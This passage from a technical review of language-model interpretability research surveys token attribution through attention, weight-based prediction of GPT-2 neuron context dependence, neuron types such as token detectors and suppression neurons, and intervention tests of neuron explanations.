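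Several later projects try to reduce the number of terms. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a few interpretable directions in which queries and keys align, and attribute attention scores to those directions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models to use less attention. In one prompt that asks for an opposite, only five connections between positions carried 80 per cent of the attribution from the features for "large" to the answer "small". A team at Fudan University has added nodes for attention to the graphs, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

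### Dividing credit between content and attention

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) propose UNPACK, a method that gives each token a share of the credit, including credit for its influence on attention. UNPACK starts from a target and passes the target's credit backwards through the model, without gradients or edits. When credit reaches an attention head, UNPACK divides it among the positions the head attended to, according to how much each one contributed to the output. It then splits each position's credit into equal thirds, which go to whatever produced the value, the key and the query.

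In the example about colours, "second" would therefore get some of the credit that flows through the query. The amount depends on the equal split, which is a convention rather than a measurement. UNPACK must also handle contributions that nearly cancel. If two components contribute 10 and −9, dividing each by their sum would give shares of 1,000 and −900 per cent, and such numbers would grow from layer to layer. UNPACK therefore limits how small the denominator can be, which loses some credit. Chen and colleagues report that their results stay stable when they vary such choices.

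They tested the method on sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, where GPT-2 small has to avoid repeating "John". Normally, a name in the text gets credit for predicting itself, because the model can copy it. The second "John" should lose that credit, because it triggers the heads that suppress the name. The researchers scored this loss of credit on a scale where 0 means none of it disappeared and 1 means all of it did. UNPACK scored 1.09. AttnLRP, which passes credit through the softmax, scored 0.89, and CP-LRP, a variant that holds attention fixed, scored 0.67. CP-LRP can detect part of the suppression because the fixed attention weights already reflect it. If a head no longer attends to the second "John", that token gets little credit through the head, whatever caused the change. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct values, so a higher score does not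 prove that a method is better.

Even a correct account of contributions can differ from the effect of an edit. UNPACK gave high credit to components in the first layer of GPT-2 small on every prompt. Chen and colleagues compared the original sentences with similar ones in which no name repeats. In the sentences without a repeated name, components that earlier experiments had shown to matter for the task appeared less often among the important inputs, by 30 to 70 percentage points in layers 2 to 6, but the first-layer components hardly changed. Chen and colleagues interpret the first-layer contributions as something like a bias that is present whatever the task.

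The same distinction applies to tokens. A word can receive a large share of an activation and still be incidental, if any other word in its place would have contributed as much. Comparing attributions on two matched texts can reveal this, but it requires choosing the texts as carefully as for a replacement test.

### Agreement with perturbation tests

The most direct check of an attribution is to remove tokens in order of their attributed importance. Chen and colleagues did this on 300 sentences with GPT-2 small. They set token embeddings to zero one at a time, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and tracked the probability of the predicted word. If the attribution is good, the probability falls early in the first case and late in the second. The table gives the average area between the two probability curves and the share of sentences for which that area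 was positive.

| Method | Area between the curves | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP (attention fixed) | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random order | −0.001 | 49% |

All four methods do far better than chance. AttnLRP and CP-LRP are closely related, so the difference between their scores gives some idea of how much treating attention as fixed worsens the results. But Information Flow Routes does almost as well as UNPACK, even though its scores do not depend on which word the researcher wants to explain. Methods therefore seem able to do well on this test by finding tokens that matter to the model in general, which is easier than finding those that matter to a specific prediction or neuron. Zeroing the embeddings also produces very unnatural input.

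Liu and colleagues ran token-removal tests on six newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using two datasets. Their two scores based on the whole prediction did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 model-dataset pairs. This comparison between methods doesn't guarantee that the best one finds every essential token.

For units inside the model, attributions agree well with interventions over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in their graphs and the effect of switching the first feature off. One layer after an intervention, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but the errors grew from layer to layer. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.72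 to 0.96 within layers between the strength of a component's connections and the damage from cutting them. Attributing a neuron's activation to a token requires tracing its influence through every layer in between, so attributions for neurons in late layers call for the most caution.

None of these tests edited the input and measured the activation of a single neuron. A researcher can do that in a few runs by replacing the tokens with the highest attributions and comparing the drop in activation with the drop from replacing the same number of random tokens. Because tokens can be redundant, it is important to replace the top ones together as well as separately. In the toy neuron's text, integrated gradients would narrow perhaps 100 tokens to the three cues, few enough to test in every combination.

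## Predicting token dependence from the weights alone

Attribution can identify a few candidate tokens in a text, but the result applies only to that text. A neuron's weights are the same for every text, so they should determine how it responds even to tokens that don't appear in any example. For many neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a researcher can calculate from the weights roughly how much each token in the vocabulary would raise or lower the neuron's input if it occurred earlier in the text.

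The effect of the firing token itself is easy to calculate. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) multiply every token's embedding by a feature's input weights, which requires no text. For one transcoder feature in GPT-2 small's first layer, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to the endings of European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

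A context token can affect the neuron only through attention. Its effect through one head is the attention weight it receives, multiplied by the effect its value vector would have at an attention weight of 1. In the first layer, the model's weights determine the value vector's effect, but the attention weight depends on every other token in the text, because the softmax divides by a sum over all of them. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) works around this dependence for six of the twelve heads in GPT-2 small's first layer.

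### Splitting attention into position and content

The input to GPT-2's first layer at each position is a token vector plus a position vector. Apart from layer normalisation, the key is a linear function of this sum, so an attention score splits into a positional part and a content part. The softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns the sum into a product:

A(t, j) ≈ p(j) × c(x_j) / D,

D = Σ p(m) × c(x_m), summing over all positions m ≤ t.

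Here t is the position of the firing token and x_j is the token at position j. The positional weight p(j) is the attention that position j would receive if all the tokens were identical, so the positional weights sum to one. The content factor c(x_j) measures how strongly the head favours the token x_j, and D is the softmax denominator. The positional weights and content factors also depend on t and the firing token, so the analysis holds t and the firing token fixed.

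Suppose two positions have positional weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their tokens have content factors of 1 and 3. The products are 0.6 and 1.2, their sum D is 1.8, and the attention weights are 1/3 and 2/3.

The split is only approximate because layer normalisation divides by a length that depends on the token and the position together. Gibson estimates this length using the fact that token and position vectors are nearly perpendicular in GPT-2. On 100 random web texts, the approximation typically moved about 5 per cent of a head's attention to the wrong positions. This error should matter little for a neuron that adds up small effects from many tokens, but it could matter more for a neuron that depends on one token.

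### A nearly constant denominator

D is a weighted average of the content factors in the text, and an average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few. If the context tokens were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the variance of D would be

Var(D) = Var(c) × Σ p(j)².

If a head spreads its positional weight evenly over m tokens, the squared weights sum to 1/m, so the standard deviation of D is about 14 per cent of a single content factor's with 50 tokens and about 45 per cent with five.

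A companion post, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, groups the heads by behaviour. Heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 have positional weights that decay gradually over about 50 tokens. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the previous five tokens, heads 1 and 5 attend to copies of the current token, and the role of head 11 is unclear.

Words in real texts are not independent, so Gibson also measured D for the six broad heads on 1,000 web texts, with "the" as the firing token. The values clustered around a central value in each head. They varied most in heads 0, 6 and 8. These heads give common words such as "of" more or less weight than other words, and texts differ in how many common words they contain. Computer code produced outliers in heads 6 and 8.

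Because D is this stable, estimating it takes only one text, not a large corpus. Gibson runs the model on a calibration text with an average share of common words, records D for each of the six heads, and uses the same values for all other texts. The method therefore still needs some data, and *Positional kernels of attention heads* concedes that a purely weight-based analysis is impossible here.

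### One number for each token

Once D is fixed, a token's effect on a neuron through these heads depends only on the token and its position. For a neuron with input weights w_in, the contribution of token v is

C(v) = Σ c_h(v) × (o_h(v) · w_in) / (D_h × s), summing over the six heads h.

Here o_h(v) is the vector that head h would add at the firing position if it gave all its attention to v. The head's content factor is c_h(v), its denominator from the calibration text is D_h, and s is the number by which layer normalisation divides the residual stream before the MLP. Because the six heads have similar positional weights, Gibson uses one shared set of weights p(j). The combined input from these heads is then

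contextual input ≈ Σ p(j) × C(x_j), summing over all positions j ≤ t.

In the formula, each token adds its own amount regardless of its neighbours, and word order matters only because nearer tokens have more weight. Through these heads, a first-layer neuron can detect that a text is in Spanish or about football, because such texts contain a different mix of tokens. But it can distinguish "not very good" from "very good, not" only by small differences in positional weight. The rest of the neuron's input comes from the firing token, the other six heads and the bias.

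To find neurons that are sensitive to context, Gibson calculated C for all 50,257 tokens and each of the 3,072 neurons in the layer. Gibson kept neurons whose 20th-largest absolute contribution exceeded 5.0, a threshold chosen to select at least 100 neurons. Using the 20th-largest value makes it less likely that a neuron is selected because of a few odd tokens. All the experiments in the paper took less than ten minutes on one GPU.

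Most of the selected neurons had a recognisable theme, such as astronomy, American football or cryptocurrency. But the published list probably makes them look tidier than they are, because the language model that labelled them, DeepSeek-R1, was instructed to leave out any whose top tokens were mostly fragments or strange strings.

### Neuron 704

Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. Its largest positive contributions come from tokens such as "British", "London", "£", "colour", "favourite", "whilst" and "NHS", and its most negative from tokens such as "color", "favorite", "mom", "gotten", "Texas" and "baseball". The negative tokens inhibit the neuron, and *Positional kernels of attention heads* treats them as equally important to it as the positive tokens. A list of top-activating examples would rarely contain them. The calibration text did not activate the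 neuron, so the neuron's role was not inferred from that text.

Some of the top tokens are fragments, including "recogn", "emphas" and "analys". GPT-2 has a single token for "recognize", and its contribution is among the most negative. But GPT-2 presumably has to split "recognise" into "recogn" and an ending, so the fragment "recogn" is evidence of British spelling even though both spellings contain those letters. Someone reading whole words in example texts could easily miss this.

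The neuron also combines spelling with subject matter. In an American article about London, "London" would raise its input and "color" would lower it. A researcher could separate the two influences by varying the spelling and the place names in a two-by-two design. The formula predicts that their effects on the neuron's input are additive.

### Comparing the predictions with the model

To test the formula, Gibson replaced the token at the firing position with "the", ran the model, and measured how much the six heads contributed to the neuron's input. Across 1,000 random web texts, the median correlation between predicted and measured contributions was 0.95 for the selected neurons, and the predictions left a median of 14 per cent of the variance unexplained. With a correlation of 0.95, predictions with the right scale and average would leave only about 10 per cent unexplained, so the predictions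 are also somewhat biased. Gibson mentions a small systematic bias but has no explanation for it.

The formula worked well for an astronomy neuron. For a neuron that responds to religious texts, it consistently underestimated the contribution on the Bible, which has an unusual share of common words. Calibrating on a text from the same domain could reduce such errors.

These figures cover only the input from the six heads. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* estimates a neuron's whole input, using rougher approximations for the remaining heads. The estimates followed the real values overall and mostly predicted correctly when the neuron would fire, but individual values were off by about 0.5 in either direction. Both comparisons test only the total over a text, not the contribution of any single token. Checking the value for "colour", for example, would require replacing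 that word and measuring the change.

### Many small contributions

For a neuron like 704, that change may be very small. In an invented example, a text contains 40 British spellings, each with a contribution of 5 and a positional weight of 0.01, so each adds 0.05 to the neuron's input. If the other tokens add nothing and the bias is zero, the input is 2, and so is the activation with a ReLU. Replacing one British spelling with a neutral word lowers the activation to 1.95, a drop of 2.5 per cent. N2G would classify all 40 words as incidental at its importance threshold of 75 per cent, and even at a threshold of 5 per cent, although together they cause the entire activation.

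Unlike with redundant tokens, each replaced spelling lowers the activation slightly, and these drops add up. Replacing larger and larger groups of spellings distinguishes the two cases. The table compares this neuron with two other invented neurons that have the same activation on the full text.

| British spellings replaced | Every spelling adds 0.05 | Any five spellings are enough | Spelling has no effect |
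|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 36 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

A researcher who does not yet suspect spelling can replace a random half of the context tokens with neutral ones, and repeat this with different halves. For the neuron that adds up 40 small contributions, the activation would usually fall to between 0.7 and 1.3. If the neuron depended on a single token instead, its activation would be 2 in about half of the trials and 0 in the rest. The researcher can therefore use the spread of the results to judge whether the activation depends mainly on a few tokens, without knowing which ones.

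Replacing the whole class of tokens tests a hypothesis more directly. For example, changing every British spelling to its American equivalent preserves the meaning and topic. If each American spelling contributes −0.05, the neuron's input falls from 2 to −2, twice the change that neutral words would produce. Pairs such as "colour" and "color" are suitable because each word is one token in GPT-2, whereas changing "recognise" to "recognize" would probably shift the positions of later tokens.

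The bias also affects the result of single replacements. With a bias of −1.95, the activation on the full text would be only 0.05, and replacing any one of the 40 spellings would bring it to zero. All 40 would then count as essential, although each contributes exactly as much to the neuron's input as before. Recording the neuron's input as well as its activation avoids this confusion.

Truncation can make a spread-out dependence look concentrated. The positional weights always add up to one, so the heads compute an average, and a short text with the same mix of words can produce the same input as a long one. If truncation leaves five tokens with equal positional weights, and two of them are British spellings, those two contribute 0.2 × 5 each, or 2 in total. Blanking either one would halve the activation, so the neuron would seem to depend on two particular words. Adding GPT-2's end-of-text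 token at the start also changes the result, because, according to *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, that token draws enough attention to weaken the six heads' influence over roughly the first 50 tokens.

### How GPT-2 joins word pieces

Short-range dependence differs because a single nearby token can receive most of a head's attention. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) studies how the first layer of GPT-2 joins the pieces of a word or name that the tokeniser has split. It divides each attention score into six terms. One term compares the two tokens, one compares their positions, and two combine a token with a position. The other two come from a constant in the query, and one depends only on the earlier token while the other depends only on that token's position.

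The term that compares tokens can be calculated for every pair in the vocabulary without running the model. When the current token is "iens", the earlier token with the highest score in heads 4 and 7 is " sap", which completes "sapiens". In head 7, the next highest is "Al", which completes "Aliens". "Liber" also scores high when the current token is "tarian", as does " Albert" when it is " Einstein".

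To check whether such pairs were typical, Kamoda and colleagues compared the scores with how often one token follows another in a large collection of web text. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, head 7 scored 0.88 on average at picking out the frequent pairs. Head 11, whose role the companion post did not determine, came next with 0.81. Heads 6 and 0 scored 0.79 and 0.73, higher than head 4, even though they spread their attention over about 50 tokens. Showing that a head joins adjacent tokens therefore requires evidence that it favours nearby positions as well as frequent pairs.

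In head 7, the sum of the positional terms rises towards the current token, so the head attends more to nearby tokens, whatever they are. Attention on real texts followed the same pattern. In head 1, the positional terms predicted attention poorly because the head's tendency to attend to copies of the current token outweighed them.

These results show which tokens can easily reach a neuron from a short distance, but not whether its activation depends on them. That also depends on the value vectors and the neuron's input weights, which Kamoda and colleagues do not analyse. A neuron that fires at "iens" after " sap" is still a good candidate for a replacement test, since one token probably accounts for much of the effect. Treating the denominator as constant would be a poor approximation here, because it depends on only a few tokens.

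The study also traces part of GPT-2's attention to the first token to layer normalisation. The first position's vector has an unusually large variance, so normalisation divides it by a larger number. This moves a negative attention score closer to zero, which gives the first token more attention. In longer texts, nearby tokens increasingly outscore it, so truncating a text may strengthen the first token's influence.

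### Why later layers are harder

Even in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the published contributions apply only to the firing token "the" halfway through the model's maximum context. A different firing token changes the queries, so the heads may favour different context tokens. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies this as probably the main source of error for firing tokens other than "the", and heads 0 and 2 seem to be affected most.

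In later layers, the same token can have a different vector in every text, because the residual stream also contains the results of earlier layers. One number per vocabulary token is therefore no longer enough to predict how a neuron depends on its input tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the strength of the direct connection between two transcoder features at the same position can still be computed from the weights. But the effect also depends on the earlier feature's activation, as in an attribution graph, and computing that activation requires running the model on a text.

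This is a serious limitation because neurons in later layers often depend on distant tokens, as *ADAG* found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama also rotates queries and keys, so the effects of position and content don't separate neatly, even in the first layer. With such rotations, a head could attend more to one token than another at some distances and less at others. Gibson could not rule this out in a preliminary look at the Pythia models.

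*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that extracts information from the weights of later neurons. It compares a neuron's weight vector with the vectors the model uses to predict each vocabulary token. It then searches for directions that are similar to the weight vector but strongly match only a small set of tokens, and treats each as one of the patterns the neuron responds to. The search uses no texts.

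To test these directions, a language model described each one and wrote 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not. A direction passed if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on the matching texts. In the main experiments, 46 to 71 per cent of the directions passed, compared with 17 to 25 per cent for the random baseline. The descriptions also drew on top-activating examples, so this did not test the weights alone.

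More importantly, ROTATE describes what the neuron responds to in the residual stream at the position where it fires, but doesn't identify which context tokens put it there. For example, the weights of the Texas neurons in Llama might match the token "Texas", but showing that "Dallas" activated them would still require tracing or editing the text.

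## From input dependence to what a neuron does

Even a complete list of the tokens that activate a neuron does not show what the neuron contributes to the model's predictions. Two neurons with the same input weights and bias fire on the same texts, but if their output weights are opposite, their contributions to the residual stream cancel. Surveys of whole models have therefore covered what neurons change as well as what makes them fire.

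### Neurons sorted by the context they need

Some neurons depend only on the current token. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded which neurons fire in Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations and it fired at least 95 per cent of the time when one of them appeared. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2 per cent of its 2.4 million neurons. Most respond to several forms of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of neurons never fired over 20 million tokens, although they may respond to patterns too rare to appear in that sample.

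Other neurons respond to short sequences of tokens, or n-grams. Voita and colleagues repeated their analysis with pairs and triples of tokens, and again found more specialised neurons in larger models. But this method only records which sequences occur when a neuron fires, so when tokens usually occur together, it cannot show which of them the neuron depends on.

The evidence is better for neurons that depend on the previous token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron that fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, whatever the current token is. Because the current token varies so much when the neuron fires, it is unlikely to be the cause.

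Gurnee and colleagues looked for universal neurons, which fire on the same inputs in separately trained copies of a model. They ran five copies of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron, found the most correlated neuron in each of the other copies. A neuron counted as universal if the average of these correlations exceeded the average for random mixtures of neurons by more than 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent in GPT2-small.

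The most common universal neurons respond to a single token and occur mainly in the first two layers. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a neuron that fires most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. Neurons that depend on the previous token are most common in layers 4 to 6.

Neurons that join the pieces of a split word are harder to count. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that work together, and a language model classified 8 per cent of the groups as completing words. The neurons in these groups are most common in the first layer, with a smaller peak around layers 15 to 17. Kamoda and colleagues also found attention heads that join word pieces in the first layer of GPT-2.

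Some neurons respond to position and hardly at all to words. Voita and colleagues found ten such neurons in the second layer of the smallest OPT model. Each fires only in certain ranges of positions, and together they cover every position in the text. The ranges were the same in Wikipedia articles, mathematics and computer code. Larger OPT models have no neurons that mark position this precisely. A small model trained without any position vectors still developed position neurons, but they were less exact.

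Neurons at the other extreme depend on many words spread over a text, like neuron 704 with its British spellings. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for medical abstracts, for places in Canada, Japan or Latin America, and for text that is not in English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) locates the neurons for particular languages mostly in the earliest and latest layers of two more recent models, Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM3-3B. Such neurons also affect predictions. When *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) set the neurons for one language or culture to zero, the model became worse mainly at text from that language or culture. Zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect.

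Some neurons fire just before a particular word. Their essential tokens can differ completely between texts, because many contexts make the same word likely. These neurons become more common in the second half of GPT2-medium, which fits N2G's finding that neurons in later layers depend on more context.

A neuron can belong to several of these kinds at once. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, describes a neuron in a small Gemma 3 model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. An automatic description of this neuron scored 0.93, so a high score does not guarantee that a neuron has only one kind of trigger.

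### What the neuron adds to the model

When a neuron fires, the MLP multiplies its activation a by a vector of output weights, w_out, and adds the result to the residual stream. At the end of the model, each token v in the vocabulary gets a score as a possible next token, called a logit. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the neuron's direct effect on that score is

change in score of v = a × (w_out · u_v),

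where u_v is the vector with which the model scores v. The neuron also has indirect effects if later attention heads and neurons respond to what it added.

A neuron can directly lower the score of the token that activates it. More than 80 per cent of the token detectors in OPT have output weights that point away from the tokens they detect. One neuron fires on "weather", lowers that word's score and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions". Voita and colleagues interpret this suppression as removing the current word to make room for the next one.

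Gurnee and colleagues found an even more misleading case near the end of GPT2-medium, where many neurons lower the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years. These suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one they suppress. Someone reading the top-activating examples of a year-suppressing neuron would see a year after each token it fires on and conclude that the neuron predicts years. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain, and keep the model from being overconfident.

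Some neurons barely change which tokens the model ranks highest, but have other effects that a list of their triggers would not reveal. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT2-medium has large output weights that are nearly perpendicular to every token's vector. When it fires, it lengthens the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else. Gurnee and colleagues increased its activation and found that the model's predictions became less certain, although the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. Another neuron makes an attention head in the next layer attend more to the start token, which reduces the head's output.

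Most of these results come from GPT-2 and OPT, so it is unclear how far they apply to current models. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of every neuron in 12 models with gated neurons. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons, and up to half of those in layers 7 to 11, add or remove a direction close to one they detect. Most of these neurons strengthen the direction. In gated models, neurons that weaken what they detect are concentrated in later layers, whereas the previous surveys found them mostly in early layers.

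Gerstner and Schütze also examined six late neurons in OLMo that each promote a clear set of tokens, and found that their triggers varied widely. One promotes "review" when the model already predicts that word. Another promotes "these" when the model predicts "today" or "nowadays", probably because "these days" would fit too.

On a larger scale, Shilov and colleagues sorted neurons by their effects. They used gradients to find the neurons that mattered most for each of ten million predictions by Llama 3.1 8B, then grouped neurons that often mattered together. They tested each group on new texts. A group passed on a text if zeroing it changed the prediction substantially and zeroing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers changed it very little. A language model then classified the groups that passed on at least ten texts.

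| What the group does | Share of groups | Share of explained texts |
|---|---|---|
| Completes common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppresses particular tokens | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Handles formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Promotes words on a topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completes words from pieces | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieves or computes information | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Handles grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

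Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of texts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. Most predictions therefore remain unexplained, either because they involve more neurons or because the search missed the right groups. The search considered only neurons at the last position, so it could not find a neuron that processes an earlier word and passes the result on.

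### The " an" neuron

Researchers have evidence of both what triggers neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large and what effect it has. Its discoverers wanted to know how the model chooses between " a" and " an" before producing the word that follows. They gave the model a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", and it predicted " an" with 64 per cent probability. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", the model preferred " a".

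They then ran the "lemon" text again, restoring one neuron at a time to its activation from the "apple" text. Restoring neuron 892 brought back 50 per cent of the original preference for " an" over " a". Restoring the whole layer brought back 49 per cent, so the other neurons in the layer had almost no net effect.

This experiment also shows that the neuron's activation at "picked" depends on whether the text contains "apple" or "lemon". Restoring an activation can only have an effect if it differed between the two texts, and the texts differ only in that word. The activation would probably stay about the same if "apple" were changed to "orange", since both take " an", but the experiment did not test this.

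The neuron's output weights match " an" more closely than any other token. On about ten million tokens of varied text, the share of positions where the model's top prediction was " an" rose with the neuron's activation, somewhat noisily at lower activations, and reached 100 per cent at the highest. The model's top prediction often differs from the actual next word. " An" occurred about 12,000 times in these texts but was the top prediction only about 1,500 times.

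Few neurons match a single token this closely. The neuron most closely matched to " though" also promotes " however", and its activation indicated much less reliably whether the model would predict " though".

### Which attention heads supply the context

If a neuron fires before a particular word in many contexts, different attention heads may activate it in each one. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, tested this with neurons whose output weights match a single token. In GPT-2 Large, they took 40 such neurons from each of the last five layers and found the 20 texts that activated each one most. They shortened each text from the left as far as they could while keeping at least 80 per cent of the activation.

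Each head's score was the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights, which measures how much the head adds directly to the neuron's input. A head counted as active on a text if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average head's.

One head was active for the " as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". The neuron for "number" received input from one head in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and from another in phrases like "passport number". A single description of what triggers either neuron would not show that different heads respond to different phrases.

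GPT-4 wrote an explanation of when each head was active and used it to classify ten new texts. The average score was 0.575, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, so the clear examples are not typical. GPT-4 also failed to recognise heads that respond to repeated phrases. It sometimes attributed their activity to text length, an artefact of the shortening, presumably because those texts had to keep the earlier copy of the phrase.

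To check that the heads mattered, Neo and colleagues switched them off and measured the probability of the neuron's word. The probability fell more on texts where the head had been active, and the difference was statistically significant but small. They suggest that similar heads, or backup heads, may have compensated. Their method also identifies heads rather than tokens, so finding out whether the first "as" in "as early as" is essential would still require replacing it.

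### A neuron that detects German

A neuron's effects can change even when the inputs that activate it stay almost the same. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a neuron that fires on German text (neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M). A threshold on its activation distinguished German from English with an F1 of 0.97. To measure the neuron's importance, they fixed its activation at its average on English text. This raised the model's loss on German text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, by more than 10 per cent.

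Part of the effect is direct, because the neuron raises the scores of common German words. The rest comes from later neurons that continue three-token German sequences only when the German neuron is active. On 189 such sequences, fixing the neuron's activation more than doubled the loss. Quirke and colleagues chose these sequences because the neuron mattered for them, so the figure does not describe German sequences in general. The effect also held when the sequences followed 20 randomly chosen common German tokens, so it does not need a coherent German sentence.

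Quirke and colleagues then examined saved copies of the model from different stages of training. By the 13th copy, the neuron detected German with an F1 of 0.9. But in the 20th, fixing its activation raised the loss on German by only 0.4 per cent, and the effect did not exceed 10 per cent until around the 100th. Early in training, the model could predict the three-token sequences without this neuron, and only later did it come to depend on the neuron.

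In total, 229 neurons detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Quirke and colleagues fixed the activations of these neurons one at a time, and for most of them this had no noticeable effect on the loss. Those neurons may have been useless, or other neurons may have carried the same information about the language, which the model could have used instead.

### Swapping activations to test explanations

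Huang and colleagues tested explanations of neurons against the neurons' effects on the model's output as well as their activations. Their "intervention mode" treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron carries the concept named in the explanation. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

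They applied this test to explanations that mention numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations, which cover about 80,000 neurons, or 27 per cent of those in the model. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked neurons in three ways: at random, by how confidently OpenAI's pipeline linked them to the concept, and by how well their activations tracked the relevant tokens in the test texts. They then swapped the activations of the top 1 per cent of neurons, the top 6 per cent, and so on up to all of them, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.

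Neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as random ones, except on tasks with numbers, where they did better. Neurons chosen by their activations did far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons ranked this way accounted for 80 per cent of the effect of swapping the whole layer, but that is still 1,280 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

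The test is demanding because it counts only complete changes of answer. A neuron that shifted the model's preference halfway, as the " an" neuron did, could fail it. Choosing neurons by their activations also had an advantage, since it used the same texts as the test. Even so, the large gap between the two rankings shows that the failure was not entirely due to the neurons themselves, because better information about when they fire identified more effective ones.

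### Why a good match can have little effect

Huang and colleagues conclude that single neurons are not the best unit for understanding what causes a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues also treat the small share of universal neurons as evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for most behaviours. Similarly, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's 307,000 neurons. But that number also depends on how well GPT-4 explains neurons. The small share of universal neurons is also indirect evidence, because a neuron can have a clear role in one model even if another model has no matching neuron.

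More recent results make neurons look more useful as units of analysis. Arora and colleagues changed Llama's answers by suppressing a few neurons that link Dallas to Texas. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions, while zeroing all the others had very little effect. These results support treating small, well-chosen sets of neurons as units, but they do not show that most neurons have an important role on their own.

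Poor explanations account better for part of Huang and colleagues' result. Even high-scoring explanations had done poorly in the observational test, so a ranking of neurons based on explanations was bound to include many irrelevant ones. The explanations were also often vague. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's explanations contain "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. Repeating the swaps with more accurate descriptions, such as those by Choi and colleagues, would show how much of the failure came from the explanations.

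The clearest evidence that other neurons compensate comes from a group of six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons matter after " an" and promote words that begin with a vowel, whereas the GPT-2 neuron fires before " an". On 100 texts, they zeroed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the group's six layers and then removed every combination of the six. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more.

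| Neurons removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest. Keeping it alone reduces the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Removing neurons one at a time would therefore miss all six, just as deleting one cue at a time misses the toy neuron's dependence on its cues. In a less redundant group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

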